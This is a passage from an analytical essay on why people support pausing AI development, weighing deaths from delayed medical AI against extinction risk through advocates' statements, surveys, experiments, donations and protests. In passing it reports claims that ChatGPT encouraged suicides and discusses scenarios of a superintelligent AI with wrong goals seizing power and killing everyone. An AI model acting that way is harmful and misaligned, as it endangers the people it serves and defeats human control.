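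Besides extinction, she talked about harms she said AI had already done. She attributed 18 deaths to ChatGPT, including suicides it had encouraged, and cited an estimate that AI had eliminated 90,000 jobs in the past year. She also wants people to decide together what kind of society they live in, rather than accept whatever technology brings.

When the interviewer mentioned hopes that AI would cure cancer, Elmore said that if the companies wanted to cure cancer, "they'd start with cancer". She also described politicians' talk of balancing benefits against risks as "a very old line". In the first remark, she questions the companies' sincerity and assumes that cancer research would do well enough without general-purpose AI, which Barnett disputes. The woman with cancer could not learn from either remark how many people might die during a pause, or why Elmore thinks a pause is worth those deaths.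 Elmore may believe that few people would die, or she may not have tried to work out the number. In either case, her answer is not evidence that she has weighed the sick against the far future and chosen the far future.

Elmore says in the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore* that existential safety means the safety of "every person and every animal", and that she feels a duty to protect sentient creatures. Her concern extends well beyond the eight billion people now alive, though animals alive today would presumably also die in the worst AI catastrophes.

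PauseAI US describes itself as a coalition of people who want a pause for any reason. It includes artists who fear losing their work, actors who want to control the use of their faces and voices, and diplomats worried about poor countries. Most of the leaders worry mainly about extinction, and one also wants a pause in case developers create digital minds that can suffer. The group says its supporters need not choose between near-term and long-term concerns, because a pause would help with both. That is true of the dangers its members fear, but a pause would not help a patient who might have lived longer with AI's help, and her concern is also near-term.

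### From haste to a shutdown

Yudkowsky once argued for speed for much the same reason that accelerationists give today. In his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, written as a teenager, he said he had had enough of a world where 150,000 people died every day. He wanted people to build superintelligence as soon as possible so that it could end disease and old age. In 2000, he helped found the organisation that later became MIRI, originally hoping to build such a machine.

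By his own later account, he then realised that a superintelligence would not automatically be kind, and that the one he had hoped to build might have killed everyone. He changed his mind mainly about what superintelligence would do, and he still objected to death. He has urged people to arrange for cryonics, and when his younger brother died in 2004, he wrote about the loss with undiminished anger at death. Since the people who die waiting were once his reason to hurry, it is hard to accuse him of never having thought about them.

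In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that if anyone built a powerful enough AI under present conditions, every human being and all other life on Earth would soon die. He found it absurd that OpenAI planned to have a future AI work out how to make AI safe.

Yudkowsky also quoted an email from his partner, whose daughter had just lost a tooth. His partner had seen news of GPT-4's exam results the same day and was frightened by how fast everything was moving. Yudkowsky wrote of parents who see a child lose her first tooth and think that she will not get the chance to grow up. The girl was already alive, so a person-affecting view would count her in full.

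Other parts of the article show how much danger to the living he would accept. He wanted governments to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike, to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and to run some risk of nuclear war if necessary. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear attacks. He later explained that he meant conventional strikes, used as a last resort by governments enforcing an international agreement, and that he opposed violence by individuals.

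Given how likely Yudkowsky thinks extinction by AI is, the lives of people alive today are enough to justify the risk of nuclear war he would accept to prevent it, though a critic might see his position as proof that he would sacrifice billions of living people for future ones. Suppose a nuclear war would kill five billion people and AI would kill all 8.2 billion. Someone who counted only the living should then fear the AI more if it were at least 61% as likely to kill everyone as the war was to happen. Yudkowsky considers death by AI almost certain if companies continue, and he would accept only some risk of war to prevent it. Someone who put the chance of extinction by AI at 5% could not justify nearly as much risk of war without giving extra weight to humanity's survival.

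In a brief passage on medicine, the article said that if Yudkowsky could write the laws freely, he might exempt AI systems trained only on biology problems, provided they did not learn from internet text or reach the point of talking and planning. He would drop the exemption at once if it made a shutdown harder to achieve. So he saw some value in medical AI, but thought it much less important than a successful shutdown. Given his forecast that everyone will die if the shutdown fails, that is the right priority even for patients.

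He and Soares gave the same forecast in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "everyone" in the title includes the reader, and the book's main argument is about what a superintelligence built with present methods would do to the people alive at the time. Both men also care about the far future, and Soares has written that he fears AI would leave the universe worthless. But someone who accepted their estimates and didn't share that concern could still support a halt lasting decades.

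Soares said in the discussion of his post that people do a lot of damage when they resort to arguments that multiply a tiny risk by enormous stakes. As an example of what to say about AI instead, he gave "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He claimed that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the danger is really small. A reader answered that a well-known critic of Yudkowsky's arguments had put it at around 1%. If the critic is right, most readers are more likely to die of something else, and Soares would have to make a different case to them.

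He wrote MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* because he thought many people who worry about AI hide their real reasons. He urged them to say what they believe, "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He complained that people who fear the race to superintelligence often talk about AI-assisted biological weapons instead because they expect a better reception. His complaint also matters for studying advocates' motives, because a campaigner's public reasons may be the ones she expects her audience to accept.

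### Dario Amodei

Amodei runs one of the companies that campaigners want to stop, and he asks for something far milder than a ban. But few people who favour a slower pace have talked so openly about the deaths that delay can lead to. In 2025, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it made him angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down, because he knew from his father's death how much a late cure matters. His September 2026 essay opens with his father's death.

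In a Fox News interview that WXXI replayed in March 2026, he argued against stopping AI without relying on its potential benefits to sick people. He compared AI to a bus that nobody can stop but people may be able to steer. If Anthropic stopped, he said, the other American companies would carry on, and if they all stopped, China would win.

Elmore called this an excuse for doing something dangerous. She argued that Chinese companies keep up partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones. She thought that if Anthropic shut down, the Chinese companies that learn from its models would slow down too. The two disagreed about whether one company's decision would make any difference, and people who cared equally about patients could take either side.

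By September, Amodei had come to treat the pace of AI development as something the industry could change. His essay shows that someone can want slower AI while insisting that people lose a great deal when a cure comes late, though it doesn't show that he would accept a long pause.

### The open letters

Thousands of people have stated their reasons only by signing a statement that someone else wrote. The March 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs, loss of control over civilisation, and non-human minds that might eventually replace us. It raised the prospect of a flourishing future with AI but did not mention future generations or what humanity might lose if they never existed.

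In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't mention future generations or ask for a pause. Altman and Amodei signed it while their companies were building more powerful models, so a signature shows that someone took the danger seriously but not that they wanted AI development to stop.

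The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, asks for a prohibition. Its preamble lists people losing their economic role, freedom, dignity and control over events, as well as threats to national security and possible extinction. It does not mention future generations. It acknowledges that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, but does not discuss whether people might die if a prohibition delayed those benefits.

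All three texts leave the signatories' moral views open. "Extinction" can mean the deaths of everyone alive or the loss of all later generations, and people who disagree about which is worse can sign the same sentence. Signatories of the 2025 statement include Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who probably don't share a theory of population ethics. A drafter who privately cared most about the far future would still have had good reason to leave it out, because mentioning it could only have reduced the number of signatures.

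## Surveys and experiments on why people support a pause

A few weeks after the March 2023 letter appeared, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked some of its first signatories why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec 2023, *Why They're Worried*). The students emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and spoke to 21. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed, and the signatories who answered may not have been typical, but they all approved the way the students presented their views.

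Hardly any of these signatories expected companies to pause for six months, and a large majority did not foresee the catastrophe that parts of the letter warned about. A few worried most about extinction, but many were more worried about misinformation, fraud, people's attachment to chatbots, job losses or the power of a few companies. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Others hoped to push regulators to act or to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted outsiders to be able to inspect the data and methods behind OpenAI's models, but did not want the company to stop its work.

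The accusation of sacrificing patients to the far future does not fit someone who signs a letter because of fraud. It might fit James Koppel, a software researcher who told the students that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. At the full break-even rate, removing a 1% risk would justify a delay of about 16 months for the sake of people now alive, so refusing permanently requires some further reason. Koppel may count future people, or he may think it wrong to impose such a risk on anyone. The students' questionnaires would not have shown which, because they covered what made people nervous about AI and what they wanted from the letter, but not their views on future generations or patients waiting for cures.

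### The general public

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and their funders, has surveyed Americans about the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In its first survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then surveyed a new sample about the statement, asked people to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed.

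Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more (36%), and many of these people named climate change. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% against 28%). Smaller shares did not believe AI would cause extinction (23%) or said it was not a threat yet (22%). Some people gave more than one reason.

Only about 9% mentioned AI's benefits. Rethink Priorities quotes several of these respondents. One lists healthcare among many other advantages, but none says that people will die if AI comes late, which is the objection Barnett and Andreessen consider decisive. However, the statement did not call for a pause, so respondents had little reason to consider the effects of a delay.

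In the same survey, Rethink Priorities also asked people who agreed for their reasons, but it did not sort the answers, and many had simply repeated that AI was risky. In an earlier survey, 48% of respondents leaned towards thinking AI would do more good than harm, and 31% towards more harm than good. Their answers were associated with whether they supported a pause on AI research. This suggests that people's forecasts influence their views on a pause, although people who already dislike AI may also be quicker to predict harm.

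Few people name AI unprompted as a likely cause of human extinction. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

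When the polling company YouGov gave people a list to choose from in 2023, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find the danger plausible once a pollster mentions it, and that others had already thought of it but felt silly writing it down. In another of its surveys, the median American put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Naming the danger in a question may therefore produce much concern among people who seldom think about it. Such people are unlikely to have reached their views by calculating the number of lives in the far future.

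In June and July 2026, 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from February and March, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. The later survey had 1,320 respondents (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Americans' broader views of AI stayed about the same over those months, so the increase probably has more to do with data centres than with growing fear of AI itself. Someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity prices and have no opinion about a pause.

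None of these surveys asked people who support a pause why they support it. Counting supporters doesn't show their reasons, because a translator worried about her job and a philosopher worried about the distant future would both answer yes.

### Members of pause groups

Nobody appears to have published a survey of the members of PauseAI, PauseAI US or Stop AI. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, a study of what campaigners could learn from protests against genetically modified crops, gives the lack of research into AI protest groups as one reason for lower confidence in its conclusions about AI. PauseAI has an online form, *What are your concerns about AI development?*, but it warns of "large-scale harm" before asking for people's concerns. Anyone can fill it in, so the answers would not show what members in particular think.

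The next best evidence comes from a reporter's conversations at a march past the London offices of several AI companies in early 2026. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. About 300 people came, making it the largest AI protest in Britain up to then. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, protesters talk about data centres and their water use, the theft of artists' work and the power of technology companies. Three picture-book authors and illustrators feared that AI would replace them. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, worried about AI turning everyone into paperclips, though he doubted that present systems could do anything so catastrophic.

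Several marchers thought people mostly used AI for frivolous things, such as making memes, and doubted that its benefits would ever be worth the harm. Someone who believes this can support a pause without thinking it would deprive the sick of anything important. Barnett would say they badly underestimate what AI could do for medicine, which is a disagreement about facts. But reporters interview whoever is willing to talk, and some of the marchers had come with Pull the Plug, so the interviews can't show how common each motive is among PauseAI's members.

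Stop AI's appeals are also about people alive today. In a call to protest reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, the group accuses OpenAI of threatening "our jobs, our lives, and our loved ones' lives". But a recruiting slogan is weak evidence of why people join, since organisers choose words they expect to attract people.

In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes wrote that much of the public may see their cause as an abstract one "pursued on behalf of future generations". They expect the movement to grow faster once people realise that it also protects their own immediate interests, because movements that serve their supporters' immediate interests have usually done better. This gives organisers a reason to emphasise the danger to people alive today, whatever their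 own motives.

A survey of members would also have to allow for people who join because a friend asked them. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants already believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other volunteers and their organising experience, and much less in the strength of their convictions. A PauseAI member who came along with her flatmate might later sincerely give the risk of extinction as her reason, although she would never have joined on her own.

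Even a good survey of members or the public would not show what the leaders want. PauseAI's German branch finds some of its local organisers through effective altruist and AI safety groups, where people are much more likely to have read "Astronomical Waste" than the illustrators on the march are. So leaders may care more about the far future than their followers do. Critics can't infer the followers' motives from a leader's essay, nor can a leader defend her own motives by pointing to the illustrators.

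### Effective altruists and AI safety researchers

Not everyone who works on AI safety wants a pause. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the research organisation FAR AI, reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They disagreed widely about what mistakes the field had made, but one of the more common answers was that it had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. The interviewer had chosen people who took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so concern about the risk did not guarantee support for a pause even in this group.

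Seventeen people are too few to show how opinion divides, and the sample included no one from MIRI, which favours a long halt. The interviewer approached several people there, but none was available. The interviews also took place before the incidents and pauses of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

The experts had different catastrophes in mind. Seven accepted, at least in part, the usual story in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes power, and two rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or people gradually losing influence. Most of the experts used Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe", the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Someone can use that definition without caring more about the potential than about the people who would die. The standard questions covered how likely a catastrophe was and how to prevent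 it, but not why it would be bad.

### What makes extinction bad

An experiment has measured this more directly. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80% of the world's population.
- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

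Most participants ranked A best and C worst. The researchers then asked these participants whether the difference was greater between A and B or between B and C. With today's population, going from A to B means 6.6 billion deaths, and going from B to C means another 1.6 billion. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should say the first difference is greater. People who choose the second must think something besides those deaths makes extinction much worse, such as the loss of humanity's future. Schubert and colleagues describe them as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

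In the British sample of 1,251 people, the researchers gave some participants this plain version and others one of four variations. In one variation, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile and killed nobody. In the third, the researchers kept the original outcomes but told participants to consider the long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from B but not from C. In the last, they described a very long and happy future, without war, crime or depression, that humanity would enjoy in A and eventually in B.

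The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the first and last versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups, who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table shows the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked A best and C worst.

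| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues think most people answer the plain question by picturing the victims. In their view, when the catastrophe kills zebras or sterilizes people, respondents feel less for the victims and pay more attention to whether there will be later generations. The American result for sterility could have been due to chance, so this explanation has better support in Britain.

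The public's figures of 23% and 19% for the plain version support Barnett's doubt that most people care very much about humanity's long-term future. But a short reminder roughly doubled those figures, which suggests that many people did care about the future once they thought about it. Some participants may instead have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

The description of a happy future had the largest effect. Participants also read in it that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so they may have been reacting partly to that loss. If the happiness itself mattered, accelerationists who promise a wonderful future with AI are giving people a reason to hurry and a reason to be cautious, because a better future is worth reaching sooner but would also be a greater tragedy to lose.

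The last column looks like strong evidence for the accusation. Among people devoted to reducing existential risk, 24 of the 28 who judged the plain version thought, without any reminder, that the step from B to C was worse than 6.6 billion deaths. The researchers found these people in groups that overlap with those where some pause campaigners recruit.

However, the question can't distinguish people whose concern for the future swamps their concern for the living from people who give the future moderate weight. Someone who otherwise counts deaths need only think that the end of humanity is as bad as about five billion deaths, on top of those it causes, to find extinction uniquely bad. Suppose she gives it exactly that weight. Extinction is then as bad for her as 13.2 billion deaths, so a one-year pause that leads to 62 million deaths has to cut the risk by 0.47 percentage points to be worthwhile,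 compared with 0.76 if only people now alive count. She would still reject a ten-year pause that cut the risk by one point. Somebody who counts 10²³ future people would accept that pause, but both would give the same answer in the experiment.

Concern for the next generation alone would not produce that answer. If a fifth of humanity survived, the survivors would have roughly a fifth as many children over the following decades, so the first difference would still be about four times as large as the second. People who find extinction uniquely bad are presumably thinking about humanity's eventual recovery, or about things such as culture that would survive B but not C.

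The 71 participants had not said whether they wanted AI paused. The study appeared more than three years before the pause letter, and people can devote themselves to reducing existential risk because of pandemics or nuclear war. Participants chose between catastrophes and were not asked to weigh a lower risk of extinction against a patient's cure. Their answers make it likely that many people devoted to reducing existential risk attach great importance to humanity's future, but do not show whether anyone's view of a pause depends on this.

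### How the public ranks extinction

Researchers later studied how much priority people would give to preventing extinction from any cause. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) combined five online studies they ran between 2022 and 2024, four with American participants and one with Chinese participants.

In the first study, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when 251 other Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only transport and car crashes ranked lower. Polls that ask about a pause on its own may overstate support in the same way, since people can endorse many goals when they don't have to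 choose between them.

Participants disagreed sharply about where to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. Its rankings varied more than those of any other issue, and more than they would have if people had ranked it at random, so many participants must have put it near the top and many others near the bottom.

Coleman and colleagues also asked people how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became the top priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction means about 2.5 billion expected deaths. Anyone who counted an enormous number of future people would put extinction first at a far lower risk, so the typical respondent does not give future people that much weight. However, many people reason poorly about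 probabilities, and these answers may not be careful judgements.

In another study, of 1,000 Americans, the researchers tried to make the scale of extinction more vivid. They first asked some participants how high a risk to a city of one million people would have to be to become the top priority. When these participants then answered the same question about everyone on Earth, their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% among the other participants. But when they had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and goals such as healthcare, they gave preventing extinction no higher priority than the others did.

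A short course in expected value did not change people's priorities either. Participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be, using examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Bostrom used this method to conclude that a tiny cut in extinction risk can outweigh a long delay. Most participants learned it well enough to solve the practice problems. Afterwards, their median threshold for making extinction the top priority was 20%, compared with 22% among those who had not taken the course, and the two groups gave extinction almost the same priority. The trained group also thought extinction was less likely, with a median estimate of 5% compared with 12%.

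Coleman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning in roughly that way, or may have priorities that are hard to change. The course did not mention the 10²³ possible people of "Astronomical Waste", so participants never saw the multiplication that Barnett objects to. Still, the result makes it less plausible that this kind of calculation has led ordinary people to want a pause.

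In the first study, Americans also rated reasons why extinction would be bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. The first two concern more than people alive today, but neither requires adding up future lives.

Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine how much extra weight people give to those now alive. They also asked about extinction in general and never mentioned a pause. Since Americans ranked healthcare first, they might support a pause much less if it were described as delaying medical treatments than if it were described only as a safety measure.

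### Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

DAIR and AlgorithmWatch suggested that speculation about superintelligence comes at the expense of people whom AI hurts today. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its possible benefits.

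People were much more worried about AI's immediate harms, such as the reproduction of social biases, than about existential risk. The experiments did not find that headlines about catastrophe distracted readers from those harms. People seem able to worry more about one danger from AI without worrying less about another.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that readers who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. Critics can still argue that politicians, journalists and donors have to choose between the two kinds of issue. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on exploitative working conditions, even if its members care as much about workers as before. Years of campaigning may also affect people differently from reading a few headlines.

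The experiments reveal little about campaigners' motives. Someone who cares only about the far future and someone desperate to protect her own children could both write a headline about extinction that leaves readers' sympathy for present victims intact. The experiments also don't test Barnett's complaint, because Hoes and Gilardi studied only immediate harms that AI causes. To find out whether fear of extinction makes people care less about patients, researchers would have to ask about treatments that a pause might delay.

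## What pause advocates do with money, time and policy

Surveys depend on people knowing their own motives and reporting them honestly. What people do can be better evidence when it requires a sacrifice. An advocate who gave no weight to people alive today would have little reason to buy malaria nets or to exempt medical research from a ban. But most actions are consistent with several motives, and some of the best-known examples come from people who are not campaigning for a pause.

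### Room for medical AI

PauseAI says it would not restrict AI for medical diagnosis, but it has no rule specific to medicine. In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, the group says it relies on limits on size, computation and capability, and expects nearly all narrow systems to fall below them because they tend to be small. It avoids defining "narrow" because a powerful enough narrow model might pick up general abilities. A very large model could therefore exceed the limits even if it were built only to design drugs. PauseAI also supports halting relevant improvements in chips and algorithms, which could slow work on medical systems that depend on the same technology.

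Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's. Anyone who wanted to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Their proposed agreement allows exemptions for medical technology, even above the limit, unless the American or Chinese government vetoes them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require two thirds of a fifteen-member council to approve an exemption. MIRI says such exemptions are for narrow purposes, so they would presumably not cover an AI able to do a medical researcher's whole job.

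Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill includes no medical exemption, and the bill would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law expressly lifting the moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

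Sanders has campaigned for decades for public health insurance for all Americans and for cheaper medicines, so it would be strange to infer from the bill's missing exemption that he doesn't care about the sick. He may never have thought of the bill as a health measure.

When advocates do write exemptions into a ban, the exemptions are some evidence against the charge that they give living people no weight, since each one makes the ban harder to enforce. But exemptions are also politically useful, and they don't rule out swamping, because an advocate whose concern for patients is swamped would still exempt any medical system she thought harmless.

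### Deaths from delay in the proposals

PauseAI discusses the losses from a pause only in general terms. It accepts that a pause could come too early and that people "might miss out on the benefits of AI", and says society has to balance the risks against the costs of pausing. It also warns that a pause could last too long, leaving humanity exposed to other existential risks that AI might have helped it avoid. In *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments*, PauseAI responds to the claim that AI will be very beneficial by saying that it could be, but that it could also be "quite problematic" and that more time would help people develop it safely. The group does not mention patients in either discussion.

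Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, create some risk of authoritarian government, give up America's lead in AI, risk leaks of sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They do not separately list the harm to patients such as the woman with cancer, which presumably falls under the loss of useful capabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* They grant that smarter-than-human AI could bring cures much sooner and that delay would therefore lead to deaths, "if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence kills exactly the same people". They suggest that the sick and dying would have a better chance with ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools, and preserving people's brains until medicine can revive them. They add that nobody has asked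 the dying whether they want to risk their families' lives for a cure.

The strength of this answer depends on the forecast. If a launch today has a 95% chance of killing everyone, about one in twenty of the people who die during a one-year pause could have been saved, or about 3 million at most. If the chance is 5%, at most 59 million could have been saved. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people who don't believe the forecast are in a different position.

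Their alternatives, medical research and brain preservation, also have weaknesses. Medical research would continue with or without a pause, so it makes up for the delay only if someone speeds it up, which they urge readers to do. Nobody has revived a preserved brain. Still, they could hardly have written the page without thinking about people who die waiting, and they argue that a halt is better even for someone who cares only about themselves.

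### When a pause would end

The conditions for ending a pause may be better evidence of advocates' motives than the exemptions. PauseAI wants a pause "of indeterminate length" that ends when there is broad consensus that people know how to develop the most advanced AI safely and democratically. On the same page, it also says that development should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible", a much higher standard.

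Scher and colleagues think their proposed halt could last decades. They would lift it when, for example, researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to solve the problem for at least 20 years and then develop the science needed for transformative AI under human control.

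The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose a shorter period, spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

In Bostrom's timing model, someone who counted only living people would launch AI once the chance of it killing everyone had fallen to about 6%, assuming the actual death rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year. PauseAI's standard allows almost no risk, so it needs some further justification, such as concern for future people or the belief that nobody may impose even a small chance of death on everyone without their consent. PauseAI might also expect the risk to fall abruptly once researchers solve the safety problem, in which case waiting could be best for living people too.

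One of MIRI's arguments has a similar gap. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to motivate their agreement. At the full break-even rate, removing a 10% risk would justify about 13 years of delay for the sake of people now alive, or about 26 years if superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths. A longer halt would need a higher estimate of the risk or a reason beyond the number of living people saved. MIRI doesn't need such a reason, because its own estimate is much higher, but a reader persuaded by the 10% figure might. Scher and colleagues do leave world leaders free to weigh the risks and benefits of halts of different lengths.

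Campaigns don't always expect to get what they demand. PauseAI says it expects a political compromise, and that its lobbying will push policy in a general direction rather than to a precise result. A group that would be content with a five-year pause might still ask for proof of safety.

### Grants and investments

Critics often point to the money behind AI safety, much of which comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AlgorithmWatch criticised the $336 million for AI safety research from his philanthropy, Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also planned to give $300 million over three years to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save and improve lives. Those charities help people who are alive now by handing out malaria nets and vitamin supplements, mostly in Africa.

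A donor whose concern for the living was outweighed by her concern for future people would not divide her money like this. At the price Scott Alexander used, a million dollars saves about 230 lives. If the same million spent on AI safety cut the risk of extinction by only one in a hundred billion, a donor who counted 10²³ future people would expect it to save a trillion lives. She would give nothing to malaria charities unless she thought more money for AI safety would be useless.

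A divided budget is fairly good evidence that a donor's concern for future people does not swamp her concern for people alive now, but it is not conclusive. A donor who is unsure which moral view is right may give each view a share of the money, and spend one of those shares entirely according to the interests of future people. She could not divide a pause in this way, because it either happens or does not.

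Pause advocates could spend nothing on global health and still care about people alive today. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and posts about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. That is $1.2 million a year, which could save about 280 people if it were spent on malaria nets. But if a year of the campaign lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 30 million, it would on average save more people now alive than the nets would. Someone who cared only about people now alive could therefore choose the campaign if she believed it lowered the risk by that much.

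These donations are evidence about pause advocates only if the donors want a pause. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and another major safety donor, were early investors in Anthropic. But Tallinn also signed the March 2023 letter and co-founded the institute that circulated it, so investing in an AI company doesn't rule out supporting a pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade wealthy donors gave hundreds of millions of dollars to urge elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that the people they helped train found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and government.

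Most of this work would not delay a cure. Kokotajlo told the newspaper that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would hurt them. PauseAI's leaders have had to plead with the same community for money. Da Rui and Fournes call movement-building "badly neglected" and say that only PauseAI is doing it across continents. PauseAI publishes a list of its largest donors, and those donors' other gifts would be better evidence about the people behind the pause campaign than Moskovitz's are.

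### Hunger strikes and resignations

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if its main rivals agreed to stop too.

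People rarely starve themselves for a belief they don't hold, so the hunger strikes are strong evidence that the three men were sincere. But the strikes don't show whose lives the men hoped to save. A father who thinks AI will kill his children and a philosopher worried about 10²³ people who might never be born could both go on the same hunger strike, so we would have to ask them about their motives.

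Holly Elmore quit her job in animal welfare to campaign for a pause. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she wrote that she had worried for years that "we were doomed to die by misaligned AGI" (general AI with the wrong goals). She saw nothing she could do about it, so she worked to improve the world in case the disaster did not happen. She switched when a pause began to look possible. Her earlier career had helped animals that were already suffering, which fits badly with the idea that she cares only about the far future, although she did leave that work for a cause she thought mattered more. Her "we" suggests that she feared for people alive at the time, herself included.

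Others have left the AI industry. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that the group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers spent years in the industry before leaving. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose OpenAI shares that made up most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 before his shares vested, according to NDTV. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* lists him among insiders warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity.

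Forgone pay is good evidence of what someone expects to happen. Shares that pay out in several years are worth much less to a person who thinks he may be dead by then, so giving them up is a smaller sacrifice to him than it seems to an outsider. But forgone pay is not good evidence of his moral views, because people with opposite moral views can make the same forecast.

Someone who supports a pause but keeps a job at an AI company isn't necessarily insincere. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the present path. He may think he can do more good inside the company, or he may need the salary.

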